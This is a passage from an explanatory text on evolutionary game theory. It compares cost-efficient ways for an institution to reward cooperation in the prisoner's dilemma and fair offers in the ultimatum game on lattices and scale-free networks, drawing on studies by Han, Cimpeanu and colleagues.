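The population-wide rule produced high cooperation only when the threshold was above about 85 per cent. With a lower threshold, the payments raised cooperation above it, the institution stopped paying, defectors recovered, and the payments started again. This cycle resembles the back-and-forth among the three players, except that chance cannot end it here.

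The neighbourhood rule with a limit of three was the most efficient of these simple rules. It pays a cooperator if at least one of its four neighbours defects, and can be called the one-defector rule. Paying cooperators with exactly one defecting neighbour turns out to be essential.

### Why one defecting neighbour is enough

A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate has no defector to copy in the next round, so paying it can't change its behaviour. There is also no defector next to it who could copy it. In a population with many cooperators, most of the money spent under the pay-everyone rule goes to players in this position.

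If 100 defectors are scattered far apart among 9,900 cooperators and θ = 4.5, paying every cooperator costs 44,550 in that round. The one-defector rule pays only the four neighbours of each defector, which costs 2,200 even at the higher payment of 5.5. Both policies convert all 100 defectors, because each defector earns 4b = 7.2 by exploiting its four neighbours, while each of those neighbours earns 3 from its cooperating neighbours plus the payment, a total of 7.5 under the first policy and 8.5 under the second.

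A stricter rule fails with these same defectors. If the institution pays only cooperators with at least two defecting neighbours, the four players around a lone defector get nothing. They earn 3, see a neighbour who earns 7.2, and start to defect. The remaining cooperators nearby qualify for payment only after defection has spread. The institution then has to hold back defectors in every round, when it could have eliminated them earlier.

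The one-defector rule requires a higher payment. When the institution pays everyone, θ must exceed 4b − 3, or 4.2 for b = 1.8, so that the neighbours of a lone defector earn more than it does. Under the one-defector rule, the minimum is 4b − 2, or 5.2. The difference arises when two defectors sit diagonally next to each other, because the two cooperators who border both of them each earn only 2 from the game.

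When θ = 5, the two shared cooperators earn 7 each, slightly less than the defectors' 7.2, while the cooperators on the outer sides of the pair earn 3 + 5 = 8. The defectors therefore copy the outer cooperators, and the shared cooperators simultaneously copy the defectors. The next round again has two defectors on a diagonal, but the pattern has turned by 90 degrees, and it keeps turning. The institution pays the six cooperators around the pair a total of 30 per round, but never eliminates defection.

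If the institution pays everyone 5, the shared cooperators have neighbours who are farther from the defectors and earn 4 + 5 = 9. They copy these neighbours instead, and the pair disappears. Paying cooperators surrounded by cooperators therefore helps because others copy them, but a slightly larger payment at the border can replace these payments. Between 4.2 and 5.2, where the institution hasn't made that replacement, paying everyone costs less. Han and colleagues confirmed both minimum payments for other values of b and other population sizes.

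### How much the institution saved

The clearest cost figures come from a version in which players copied a random neighbour by the Fermi rule with K = 0.3. With a payment of θ = 3, paying everyone and the one-defector rule both led to full cooperation, but paying everyone cost 2.1 million and the one-defector rule cost 220,000, a saving of about 90 per cent. A payment of 3 would have been too small if players had always copied their best-earning neighbour. It was enough here because players occasionally copied a neighbour who had earned less, which broke up the repeating patterns.

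However, convergence took longer, which made paying everyone expensive. With 10,000 cooperators and θ = 3, one round costs at most 30,000, so 2.1 million covers at least 70 rounds of paying everyone. Much of that money must have gone to cooperators far from any defector while the last few defectors remained.

The institution can save slightly more if it knows what each player earns. Han and colleagues tried a rule that gave a cooperator just enough to overtake its highest-earning neighbour when that neighbour was a defector who earned more. Another rule added enough to win over nearby defectors as well. Both cost a little less than the one-defector rule under strict copying, and the second did better than the first. Most of the benefit comes from knowing where the defectors are, so an institution may find it hard to justify collecting everyone's earnings for the small extra saving.

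The 90 per cent saving is for one combination of payment, temptation and noise. It will also depend on how long the last defectors survive, because paying everyone is most wasteful near the end. It seems more certain that paying by neighbourhood saves money than that it saves 90 per cent, because the argument about surrounded cooperators applies to any lattice of this kind.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the lattice simulations in 2025, this time measuring social welfare, and the one-defector rule again did well. For a target of at least 90 per cent cooperation, a payment of about 2.6 had the lowest total cost, while about 3.0 produced the highest welfare. These simulations include the earnings of a fully cooperative population, so they avoid the problem in the well-mixed calculation. Presumably the larger payment brings cooperation sooner, and the players' extra earnings outweigh its cost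 to the institution. The right payment therefore depends on whether the institution cares about its own budget or everybody's income.

### Why larger payments did no harm

In both kinds of population, an institution unsure of the right payment could err on the high side without reducing cooperation. In the well-mixed population, the level of cooperation given by the formula rises with θ at any fixed threshold. On the lattice, Han and colleagues found full cooperation at every payment they tested above the minimum for each rule.

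On the lattice, overpaying wastes money but doesn't create richer defectors for others to copy. The payments raise only cooperators' scores, and a defector can earn at most 4b because it has at most four neighbours to exploit. The payment therefore only has to be large enough to lift cooperators' scores above 4b in the least favourable arrangement that persists.

### What the lattice suggested about hubs

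Han and colleagues concluded that institutions should look at each individual's neighbourhood and support cooperation locally, rather than wait for a signal from the whole population. They suggested applications such as drug prevention, educational aid and wildlife conservation. They expected the best policy for networks with unequal connections to depend on degree, and the later summary named scale-free networks as the next step. A lattice study of fair offers also used the same two rules.

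If the lattice results carried over to scale-free networks, local information would save money and generous payments would be safe. The one-defector rule would also lead the institution to pay hubs much more often than other players, without any special provision for them. When 95 per cent of players cooperate and defectors are scattered at random, a cooperator with 4 neighbours has a 19 per cent chance of having at least one defecting neighbour, while a cooperator with 20 neighbours has a 64 per cent chance.

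But the argument that overpayment is safe relied on each player having at most four neighbours. A defecting hub with 20 cooperating neighbours earns 36 at b = 1.8. A cooperator with two connections, one of them to that hub, would need a payment of more than 35 to outscore it, compared with 5.2 on the lattice. Han (2022) reports in a later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, that incentives on scale-free networks could harm cooperation, contrary to the findings for well-mixed and lattice populations.

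## Cooperation on scale-free networks: when paying hubs disappoints

In 2019, Cimpeanu and colleagues extended the population-wide rule and the neighbourhood rule from the lattice to scale-free networks. They also added the influence rule, which only makes sense where some players have more connections than others. In 2023 they extended the work to noisier copying. On BA networks, the influence rule had little effect unless the threshold was low enough to include poorly connected cooperators. The other two rules had larger effects, but at some payments they left fewer cooperators than there would have been without an institution.

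### The simulations

All the simulations used the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.8 on BA and DMS networks, where players have four connections on average. Each player was equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. In the best-neighbour simulations, 5,000 players copied their highest-scoring neighbour for 75 rounds. The 2023 study added simulations in which 2,000 players followed the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 for 500 rounds. Cimpeanu and colleagues used ten networks of each type with 30 runs each and averaged cooperation over the last 25 rounds.

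In the best-neighbour simulations, the institution stops paying as soon as all players behave alike. In the Fermi simulations it doesn't check for this, so if everybody cooperates and the rule pays every cooperator, it keeps spending 2,000θ per round even though there are no defectors left to copy. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore don't compare total costs between the two kinds of simulation. The continued payments also make paying everyone look more expensive within the Fermi simulations than it would be if the institution stopped once everyone cooperated.

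### How a payment can reduce cooperation

A network of sixteen players is enough to show the problem. Ruth has twelve neighbours. Six of them are linked only to her, and the other six are also linked to Hugo. Hugo has one more neighbour, Lena, who is also linked to Ivo. Ivo has no other neighbours. Hugo starts as a defector and everyone else starts as a cooperator. Each player copies the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours.

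Without an institution, Hugo earns 7 × 1.8 = 12.6 in the first round and Ruth earns 12. The six players between Hugo and Ruth copy Hugo, and so does Lena. Hugo then has nobody to exploit and earns 0, while Ruth still earns 6 from her other neighbours, so the six go back to cooperating. Lena keeps defecting because she earns 1.8 from Ivo. Ivo earns nothing and copies her. From then on, Hugo earns 10.8 from the six in the middle, which is less than Ruth's 12, and nobody changes strategy again. Thirteen of the sixteen players cooperate.

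Suppose the institution uses the neighbourhood rule with a threshold of 50 per cent and pays 5. In the first round, Lena and the six in the middle qualify. Each ends up with 6, below Hugo's 12.6, so all seven defect anyway. In the second round, Ivo qualifies, and with 5 he outscores Lena. He stays a cooperator and Lena copies him, while the six in the middle copy Ruth. Hugo again has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 12.6, and the loop starts over.

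The payment to Ivo causes the harm because it keeps bringing Lena back to cooperation. Hugo then takes 1.8 from her, which raises his score from 10.8 to 12.6, just above Ruth's. Without the payment, Lena and Ivo both end up as defectors, and Hugo permanently loses Lena's contribution.

| Who receives θ | θ | Cooperators out of 16 | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 13 | 0 |
| Cooperators with at most 50% cooperating neighbours | 1 | 13 | 6 in every round, after the first two |
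| Cooperators with at most 50% cooperating neighbours | 5 | 15 and 8 in turn | 45 every two rounds |
| Cooperators with at most 50% cooperating neighbours | 12 | 16 | 84, once |
| Ruth only | any amount | 13 | θ in every round |

At a payment of 5, the average is 11.5 cooperators. The institution would spend 1,700 over 75 rounds and end up with fewer cooperators than it could have had without paying. Any payment between 1.8 and 11.6 leads to the same loop. Above 11.6, Hugo's neighbours outscore him in the first round, he copies one of them, and the institution never has to pay again.

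Cimpeanu and colleagues describe the same effect on BA networks of 5,000 players. The harmful payments are too small for cooperators to convert the players around them, but large enough to keep those players from all becoming defectors. A group of only defectors earns nothing, so cooperators next to it can often win it back. If payments keep a few cooperators alive inside the group, the defectors earn from those cooperators and can spread to parts of the network they would otherwise never have reached. Cimpeanu (2020), in *Cost Effective Interventions in Complex Networks Using Agent-Based Modelling and Simulations*, notes that the resulting large defector clusters cannot sustain themselves, so they repeatedly grow and collapse while the institution keeps paying.

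One example uses the population-wide rule with a threshold of 80 per cent and a payment of 5. Some BA networks reach full cooperation, and others keep cycling. Many of the cycling networks would also have reached full cooperation after about 250 rounds, but the best-neighbour simulations stop at 75, so part of the measured loss is a delay. The delay would still be expensive, because paying 5 to each of 4,000 cooperators for 250 rounds costs 5 million.

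### What each rule achieved

With best-neighbour copying, the results depended heavily on the type of network:

| Rule | BA networks (low clustering) | DMS networks (high clustering) |
|---|---|---|
| Population-wide | More cooperation only with a threshold above about 90% and a very small or very large payment; less cooperation at some payments in between | Full cooperation with small payments, even if the institution starts late |
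| Neighbourhood | Full cooperation with a threshold near 100% and a large payment; less cooperation over a wider range of settings than under any other rule | Very high cooperation at most settings; cheapest with a low or intermediate threshold |
| Influence | Little change unless the threshold is low enough to include poorly connected cooperators | Little gain unless the threshold is very low or the payment very large |

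Cooperation on BA networks is already high without payments, so under the population-wide rule the institution pays nothing once the network has settled unless the threshold is above about 90 per cent. With a threshold that high, very small payments bring a small gain at low cost, while very large ones bring a big gain at a much higher cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues leave this choice to the institution.

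The neighbourhood rule was the most effective on BA networks, but also the riskiest. With a high threshold, a larger payment could lower the total cost because the network reached full cooperation sooner. With a smaller payment, the rule could do more harm than the others because it targets cooperators with defecting neighbours.

The one-defector rule was the best simple rule on the lattice. The 2023 study concludes that the opposite is true on networks with hubs, because the cheapest routes to cooperation have low or intermediate thresholds. This fits the DMS networks, but on BA networks the 2019 results favour a threshold close to 100 per cent, which is nearly the same as the one-defector rule. If exactly one neighbour defects, the share of cooperating neighbours is 50 per cent for a player with two connections, 75 per cent for one with four and 98 per cent for one with fifty, so only a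 threshold near 100 per cent covers all three. The lattice result therefore seems to hold on BA networks too, if the payment is large enough.

### Why paying hubs does little on BA networks

The influence rule pays only cooperators, so a defecting hub receives nothing. A cooperating hub on a BA network receives payments but rarely needs them.

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues followed individual players in the same game on BA networks of 4,000 players, without any payments. The players who cooperated permanently always formed one connected group that included the hubs. Permanent defectors formed several separate groups, and the players who kept switching strategies lay between the cooperators and the defectors.

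They also give a condition for a group of cooperators to be stable. A cooperator with c cooperating neighbours can resist a defecting neighbour if that defector has no more than c/b cooperating neighbours. At b = 1.8, a hub with 90 cooperating neighbours can resist a defector who exploits up to 50 players, and a payment of 5 raises this limit only to 52. The same payment matters much more to a cooperator with only 2 cooperating neighbours, because it raises the limit from 1 to 3.

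In the best-neighbour simulations, the defectors who remained on BA networks survived around players with little influence. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in public goods games, where cooperators secure the hubs and a minority of defectors with few connections may survive. However, Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, found that defection was most common among players with an intermediate number of connections, not those with the fewest. Some players with very few connections are attached only to hubs and copy them. Paying the hubs more doesn't help with moderately connected players, because many of them have other neighbours to copy.

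In Ruth's case, for example, Hugo, Lena and Ivo keep defecting no matter how much the institution pays her, because none of them is her neighbour and the six players in between earn too little for Hugo to copy them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues reached different conclusions in 2019 and 2023 about whether the influence rule can do harm. In 2019, they reported that a threshold of about 0.1 with small to intermediate payments could lower cooperation on BA networks through the cycles described above. In 2023, they wrote that the rule never leads to the exploitation of cooperators. Both statements concern best-neighbour copying on networks of 5,000 players with b = 1.8.

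A change of definition could explain the difference. In 2019 the threshold was a share of the largest degree in the network, whereas the published 2023 version divides degree by n − 1, as the fairness study does. With 5,000 players, a threshold of 0.1 under the 2023 definition requires about 500 connections. Hardly any network of this kind has a player that connected, so the institution would pay nobody and could do no harm. But the 2023 study also describes the rule as comparatively costly and says that a threshold of 1 selects the most connected player, which is true only under the 2019 definition. Until someone repeats the simulations with a single definition, it is safer to assume that the rule can do harm at low thresholds.

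### The price of outbidding a hub

When a hub does defect, converting it takes a large payment to its neighbours. A defector with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 50 × 1.8 = 90, so a neighbouring cooperator who earns 4 from the game needs a payment of more than 86 to outscore it.

Some hubs are larger than this. In *Generic scale of the "scale-free" growing networks*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin derive a player's average number of connections in the DMS model from when that player joined. In a network of 5,000 players, the formula gives about 125 connections for each of the three oldest. If one of them defects and all its neighbours cooperate, it earns about 225.

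With best-neighbour copying, one sufficiently rich neighbour is enough to convert a hub, so the institution could convert it with a single payment of 87. But the other 49 neighbours would see the hub's score of 90 and start to defect, unless they had an even richer neighbour to copy. Paying all 50 neighbours 87 each would prevent this, at a total cost of 4,350. The hub would then cooperate, earn 50 from the game and probably need no further support. Paying 87 to every cooperator in a network of 5,000 could cost about 430,000 in one round, so local information is very valuable here despite its risks.

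Under the Fermi rule, paying one neighbour is not enough to make the hub cooperate. The hub compares itself with one random neighbour per round, so it has a 2 per cent chance of picking the one who received the money. A neighbour with two connections picks the hub every second round on average and will almost certainly copy it. The institution therefore has to support many of the hub's neighbours at once, or defection will spread from the hub long before cooperation reaches it.

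Cimpeanu and colleagues report that payments on BA networks often had to be orders of magnitude larger than on the lattice, unless the institution paid nearly every cooperator. They excluded solutions that cost too much in a single round for a realistic institution. They therefore favour moderate payments, which are also the most likely to start a cycle on BA networks.

### Why clustering makes cooperation cheaper

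DMS networks have equally large hubs, yet small payments were usually enough. With best-neighbour copying and no payments, the outcome depends mostly on whether the hubs start as cooperators or defectors. If the oldest and best-connected players start as defectors, defection is likely to take over quickly. Even a minimal payment to the remaining cooperators, at any point in the decline, reversed it and led to full cooperation.

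This makes waiting a good policy on DMS networks. When the institution started paying while more than half the players still cooperated, it spent more and gained little or nothing. The most generous policies cost several orders of magnitude more than those that paid only as a last resort. On the lattice, by contrast, the population-wide rule needed a threshold above about 85 per cent.

Triangles help explain how a few cooperators can restore so much of the lost cooperation. Three cooperators who all know each other earn 2 each. A defector who knows only one of them earns 1.8 and switches to cooperation. If the three were in a chain instead, the two at the ends would earn 1 each, and a defector next to one of them would have no reason to switch. A defector who knows two members of the triangle earns 3.6 and won't switch without a payment, but any payment above 1.6 is enough. By this stage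 most defectors are surrounded by other defectors and earn little, so the institution no longer has to outbid a high-earning hub.

Assenza and colleagues studied clustering without payments, using scale-free networks of 5,000 players with the same spread of degrees and varying only the clustering, from almost none to 0.65. In the most clustered networks nearly everyone cooperated up to b = 2, while in networks without clustering cooperation declined steadily as b increased. They also explain this by triangles. Two poorly connected neighbours of a hub who are linked to each other can earn something together, so they don't automatically follow if the hub changes its behaviour.

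The protection fails when the temptation to defect, b, is high enough. Between b = 2 and b = 2.5, cooperation in the most clustered networks collapsed from a high level to zero, and defectors invaded players of every degree at once. In networks with little clustering, cooperation declined more gradually, and the hubs kept cooperating longest. Cimpeanu and colleagues present results only for b = 1.8, so their finding that clustered networks are easy to help may not hold when the temptation is stronger.

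### When players sometimes copy the wrong neighbour

In the Fermi simulations, payments that were too small still reduced cooperation on BA networks, and now they often did so on DMS networks too. These simulations ran for 500 rounds, so the 75-round limit can't be the reason. The results contradicted what Cimpeanu and colleagues expected in 2019, which was that random copying would raise cooperation and make the costly cycles rarer, or even eliminate them. Their expectation was reasonable, as noise had broken up repeating patterns on the lattice.

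Random copying also changed how much people cooperated without payments, raising cooperation on DMS networks and lowering it on BA networks. BA networks now had more to gain from an institution, whereas DMS networks had more to gain with best-neighbour copying. The kind of network that most needs help therefore depends on how people choose whom to copy, which an institution would find harder to observe than the network itself.

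The population-wide rule generally brought no improvement unless it paid virtually every cooperator. The influence rule had the same problem and needed a threshold so low that it excluded hardly anyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues call the neighbourhood rule, which requires the most information, a double-edged sword. It was the cheapest on both types of network for an institution that wanted the highest possible level of cooperation, but with the wrong threshold or payment it also produced the worst outcomes.

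Clustering still reduced the cost. For every minimum level of cooperation that Cimpeanu and colleagues considered, the cheapest successful policy cost at most a tenth as much on DMS networks as on BA networks. Part of this gap may come from the higher baseline level of cooperation on DMS networks. The comparison left out policies that never paid anyone, so if a DMS network reaches the required level without incentives, the cheapest remaining policy may spend a token amount and change almost nothing. The comparison is more informative for levels close to full cooperation, which neither network is likely to reach without incentives.

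The simulations also assume that players do not notice the rule. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that real people might change their behaviour to qualify for rewards. This could be a problem for the neighbourhood rule in particular, since it stops paying cooperators once their neighbours cooperate too.

### Combining influence and neighbourhood

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried a combined rule that pays a cooperator only if it is central enough in the network and few enough of its neighbours cooperate. They fixed the influence threshold at 0.05, varied the neighbourhood threshold and the payment, and had players copy their best-performing neighbour.

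On BA networks, the combined rule almost eliminated the harmful cycles. Cooperation rose markedly at very large payments, but the neighbourhood rule alone did better there, so adding the influence condition didn't help. On DMS networks, the combined rule performed similarly to the neighbourhood rule, but it cost slightly less and its maximum level of cooperation was slightly lower. The 2019 study recommends the combined rule for an institution that doesn't know how clustered its network is, because the rule works on DMS networks and does no harm on BA networks.

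The sixteen-player network suggests why the rule is safe. If only players with at least three connections are eligible and the payment is again 5, Ivo no longer qualifies, so he and Lena defect and Hugo's income stays below Ruth's. Ruth receives one payment, in the round when half her neighbours defect, and the network settles at 13 cooperators, as it would have without the institution. The combined rule avoids the loop by excluding the cooperators whose survival sustains it. It also rules out converting Hugo, which would have required the institution to pay his poorly connected neighbours 12 each.

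How selective the combined rule really was is unclear. The 2023 study describes a threshold of 0.05 as leaving out the least connected 5 per cent of players. No cut-off by number of connections can do that in these networks. Dorogovtsev and colleagues show that in a large DMS network the share of players with k connections is

12 / (k(k + 1)(k + 2)),

and that the distribution for BA networks has a similar form. Every player has at least two connections, and for k = 2 the formula gives one half. An institution that excludes players with the fewest connections therefore excludes half the population straight away.

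If the threshold is a share of the largest degree, as in 2019, it excludes far more players. Summing the formula gives 6 / (k(k + 1)) as the share of players with at least k connections. If the largest hub in a network of 5,000 has between 125 and 180 connections, five per cent of that is between 6.25 and 9, so a player needs at least 7 to 9 connections to qualify. Only about 7 to 11 per cent of players have that many. Under the published 2023 definition, a player would need 250 connections, which even the largest hub rarely has, so the combined rule would be almost the same as paying nobody.

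The reported savings and gains fit the 2019 definition best. If Cimpeanu and colleagues used it, the combined rule directed its payments to the best-connected tenth of the population and still brought DMS networks close to full cooperation. That would be a much stronger result for targeting than if the rule had left out only a few marginal players. It would also conflict with their general conclusion that ignoring poorly connected players makes payments unprofitable or even futile at any level of clustering. That conclusion agrees with the rest of their evidence on BA networks, but on DMS networks it may apply only to an institution that pays hubs for their influence alone, whether or not their neighbours defect.

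## Fairness: where paying hubs is cheapest and where it is not

Hubs on BA networks tend to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without payment, so an institution gains little by paying them. They have no such tendency to share fairly. Fair behaviour is relatively rare without an institution, and paying a few hubs can be the cheapest way to spread it, but only if the institution can tolerate many unfair players. When it allows at most 1 per cent of offers to be unfair, paying hubs can cost more than 30 times as much as paying by neighbourhood.

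### The ultimatum game

The studies of fairness use the ultimatum game, which goes back to a 1982 bargaining experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, here set to 1. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

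In the simulations every player takes both roles equally often. A strategy consists of an offer and an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer the player will accept. Each can be high (h = 0.6) or low (l = 0.1), which gives four strategies. The first letter stands for the offer and the second for the threshold:

| Strategy | Offers | Accepts | Earns against HH | against HL | against LH | against LL |
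|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.6 | 0.6 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HL | 0.6 | 0.1 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LH | 0.1 | 0.6 or more | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
| LL | 0.1 | 0.1 or more | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

When an LL player meets an HL player, for example, it keeps 0.9 as proposer and receives 0.6 as responder, an average of 0.75. The HL player keeps 0.4 and receives 0.1, an average of 0.25. LL does much worse against an HH player, which rejects its offer of 0.1. LL then earns nothing as proposer and 0.6 as responder, an average of 0.30. The rejection also lowers HH's payoff, since HH keeps 0.4 as proposer but earns nothing as responder, an average of 0.20.

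An offer of 0.6 is generous rather than fair, since it leaves the proposer with less than half. Cimpeanu and colleagues chose 0.6 and 0.1 because fair offers were roughly rarest at these values. They repeated the simulations with a high offer of 0.5, which is closer to what people offer in experiments, and report that their findings held.

### Strict responders make fair offers pay

The payoffs come from two separate decisions. A player who rejects low offers loses 0.05 per game against a partner who makes them, and loses nothing against anyone else. A player who offers 0.6 instead of 0.1 gains 0.20 against a strict responder, who would have rejected the low offer, and loses 0.25 against a lenient one. If a share s of a player's partners are strict, the high offer is better when

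0.20 × s > 0.25 × (1 − s),

which means when s is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

In the ultimatum game, an institution can stop paying once the population has enough strict responders, because fair offers are then more profitable than low ones. The prisoner's dilemma has no such tipping point, since a defector never earns less than a cooperator would against the same partners. Strict responders also lose nothing by being strict once nobody makes low offers. The weak point is HL players, who make fair offers but accept low ones. Among fair proposers they earn exactly as much as HH players, who reject low offers, so they can spread by chance. An LL player, who makes low offers, then earns 0.75 from each of them if it turns up later.

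### Strict selection on the lattice

An institution that wants fair sharing can pay fair proposers (HH and HL), fair responders (HH and LH), or only players who are fair in both roles (HH). In *Cost-efficient interventions for promoting fairness in the ultimatum game*, Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021) compared these three targets on a square lattice. In almost all cases, the institution spent least and achieved the most fairness by paying only HH. Looser targets were worthwhile only when players often switched strategy at random. The strict target mattered most when the institution observed only the population as a whole, and observing players locally partly made up for a looser target.

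The payoffs suggest why paying HL players on a lattice is a poor use of money. Suppose a lone LL player has four HH neighbours, each of whom has three more HH neighbours. The LL player earns 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 and each neighbour earns 3 × 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.7, so the LL player will probably become fair without any payment. If the HH players are all HL instead, the LL player earns 3.0 and its neighbours earn 1.75. The institution would have to pay each neighbour more than 1.25 for them to earn more than the LL player. Supporting HL players also preserves the players from whom LL players earn most, much as badly chosen payments in the prisoner's dilemma benefit defectors. Paying LH players has a more obvious drawback, since they make low offers themselves.

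### Moving the game to networks with hubs

An institution cannot count on the hubs of a scale-free network to be fair on their own. *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues, 2008), which studies populations without an institution, reports that hubs can make nearly any offer and still do well because they play so many games. In one version of the model, hubs offered almost everything while players with few connections were selfish, and in another version the pattern was reversed.

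In their 2023 fairness study, Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the three targets on BA and DMS networks of 2,000 players. Each player started with one of the four strategies, chosen at random, and copied neighbours by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The researchers measured fairness as the share of players who offer 0.6, regardless of what those players accept.

Under the influence rule, a threshold of 0.005 makes the ten most central players out of 2,000 eligible. Cimpeanu and colleagues ranked players either by degree or by eigenvector centrality. In the eigenvector ranking, each player's centrality x is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' centralities:

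x of a player = (1/λ) × (sum of x over its neighbours),

where λ is the largest number for which the equations for all players have a solution (the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections). One can find the values by giving everybody a 1, replacing each player's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, rescaling, and repeating until the proportions settle.

In the opening seven-player network, where Ada has four neighbours, this gives λ ≈ 2.39. If Ada's centrality is 1, Ben and Cleo have 0.72, Eve has 0.53, Dan has 0.42, Finn has 0.27 and Gus has 0.11. Dan has only one connection and Finn has two, but Dan ranks higher because his connection is to Ada. By degree, Finn would be level with Ben, Cleo and Eve. An institution that follows the eigenvector ranking therefore reaches the people around the biggest hub before it reaches someone like Finn, who links them to the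 far end of the chain.

### What a given level of fairness costs

These are the lowest total costs that Cimpeanu and colleagues found for each rule and each minimum share of fair offers:

| Rule | BA, 75% | BA, 90% | BA, 99% | DMS, 75% | DMS, 90% | DMS, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-wide | 168,655 | 176,377 | 293,956 | 294,102 | 294,102 | 342,927 |
| Neighbourhood | 112,870 | 112,870 | 112,870 | 123,497 | 123,497 | 123,497 |
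| Influence, by degree | 66,891 | 143,260 | 512,727 | 25,173 | 158,095 | 1,260,950 |
| Influence, by eigenvector | 66,252 | 190,862 | 705,906 | 14,995 | 160,555 | 4,026,960 |

At 75 per cent on BA networks, the neighbourhood rule costs 1.7 times as much as paying hubs by degree, and the population-wide rule 2.5 times as much. Choosing hubs by degree or by eigenvector centrality costs practically the same. The advantage of paying hubs is far larger on DMS networks, where the population-wide rule costs almost 20 times as much as the eigenvector rule, and the neighbourhood rule about 8 times as much.

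At a standard of 99 per cent, the cost ranking reverses. The degree rule costs 4.5 times as much as the neighbourhood rule on BA networks and 10 times as much on DMS networks. The eigenvector rule on DMS networks is the cheapest policy of all at 75 per cent but the most expensive at 99 per cent, where it costs 33 times as much as the neighbourhood rule and 12 times as much as the population-wide rule. Raising the standard from 75 to 99 per cent multiplies its cost by about 270.

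In Cimpeanu and colleagues' figures, paying hubs is cheaper than the neighbourhood rule only if the institution accepts more than one unfair player in ten. At a 90 per cent fairness standard, the better of the two hub rules costs 27 or 28 per cent more than the neighbourhood rule on both types of network. The changeover lies somewhere between 75 and 90 per cent. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper makes. It says that paying hubs avoids overspending as long as the institution accepts a small fraction of unfairness, and that on DMS networks it saves money for all but the strictest standards.

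The policies compared in the 75 per cent column also achieve different levels of fairness. The neighbourhood rule has the same cost in all three columns because a single policy meets all three standards. On a BA network, it achieves at least 99 per cent fair offers for 112,870, while paying hubs saves about 46,000 but may leave up to a quarter of the population unfair. That saving is worthwhile if 75 per cent is enough, for instance because the budget is fixed and small. If fairness above that minimum has value, the column understates the case for the neighbourhood rule.

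Clustering made cooperation at least ten times cheaper to buy under noisy copying, but it does not consistently make fairness cheaper. At 75 per cent, the hub rules are much cheaper on DMS networks, presumably in part because clustered networks start out fairer. At 99 per cent, every rule costs more on DMS than on BA networks, though the difference is only 9 per cent for the neighbourhood rule. Cimpeanu and colleagues call it a paradox that a population that starts out fairer needs more money to become completely fair. They attribute this to a small minority of unfair players that these networks also shelter.

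### Why a hub's influence runs out

Paying a hub mainly affects what happens when hubs compare earnings with each other. A hub with 50 unfair neighbours earns 50 × 0.20 = 10 if it is fair (HH) and 50 × 0.50 = 25 if it is unfair (LL). Small players will copy it in either case, because a neighbour with two connections can earn at most 1.5. But a fair hub that compares itself with a similar unfair hub will probably switch, unless it is paid more than the difference of 15. On BA networks, the cheapest degree policy at 75 per cent pays 17.78 to the top ten players, which is about the right amount for a hub of this size.

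The payment does not help the hub's neighbours once they have copied the hub. Suppose Nora is connected to a paid HH hub and to two LL players, each of whom has two more LL neighbours. When Nora becomes HH, she earns 0.50 from the hub and 0.20 from each of the others, 0.90 in all. Her LL neighbours each earn 0.30 from her and 0.50 from each of their other two neighbours, 1.30 in all. If one of them compares itself with Nora, it copies her with a probability of only 2 per cent, so fairness rarely spreads beyond her. If she compares herself with one of them, which happens in two rounds out of three, she becomes unfair again with a probability of 98 per cent, and stays unfair until she next compares herself with the hub.

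Under the neighbourhood rule the institution would pay Nora herself, since only one of her three neighbours is fair. With an extra 56 she outscores the people beyond her, and they copy her. The cost of the neighbourhood rule therefore doesn't rise with the standard, while an institution that pays by centrality can reach the edge of the network only by paying players further down the ranking. On BA networks, as the standard rises from 75 to 99 per cent, the number of eligible players under the degree policy rises from 10 to 34 and the payment from 17.78 to 31.62. On DMS networks, the number under the eigenvector policy rises from 2 to 354. The degree policy needs only 62 there, probably because many people rank high on eigenvector centrality by knowing the largest hubs, as Dan did when he outranked Finn.

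### Hub payments have no end date

The reversal has a second cause, unrelated to distance. Under the influence rule, a fair hub keeps receiving θ long after the payment has stopped making a difference, as Ada does in the seven-player network, while the payments stop under the other two rules.

The size of this effect follows from the totals. The neighbourhood policy on BA networks pays 56.23 at a time and costs 112,870 in total, so it makes about 2,007 payments over the whole run, or roughly one for each of the 2,000 players. The hub policies make between 315 and about 490 payments per hub, calculated by dividing the total by θ and by the number of eligible players. Cimpeanu and colleagues state that their simulations ran for 500,000 generations. Paying ten hubs 17.78 each throughout such a run would have cost about 89 million, but the reported figure is 66,891. The totals look much more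 like those of runs of around 500 rounds.

If so, the cost advantage of paying hubs at 75 per cent depends on how many rounds are counted. Paying ten hubs 17.78 each costs 178 per round, so after about 635 paid rounds the total would match that of the neighbourhood rule, which stops paying long before then. On DMS networks, the eigenvector policy pays only two players, costs 36 per round, and would take some 3,500 rounds to match the neighbourhood rule's total there. An institution with a short-lived problem can rely on the reported savings. For a permanent programme, they are more reliable on clustered networks than on BA networks, but perhaps not very reliable on either.

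One remedy would be to pay hubs only until the population reaches the required level, and to resume if it slips, but the study includes no such rule. Fairness also might not last if payments stopped at 75 per cent, because many players would still be surrounded by lenient responders, with whom unfair offers earn more.

### Large payments that are over quickly

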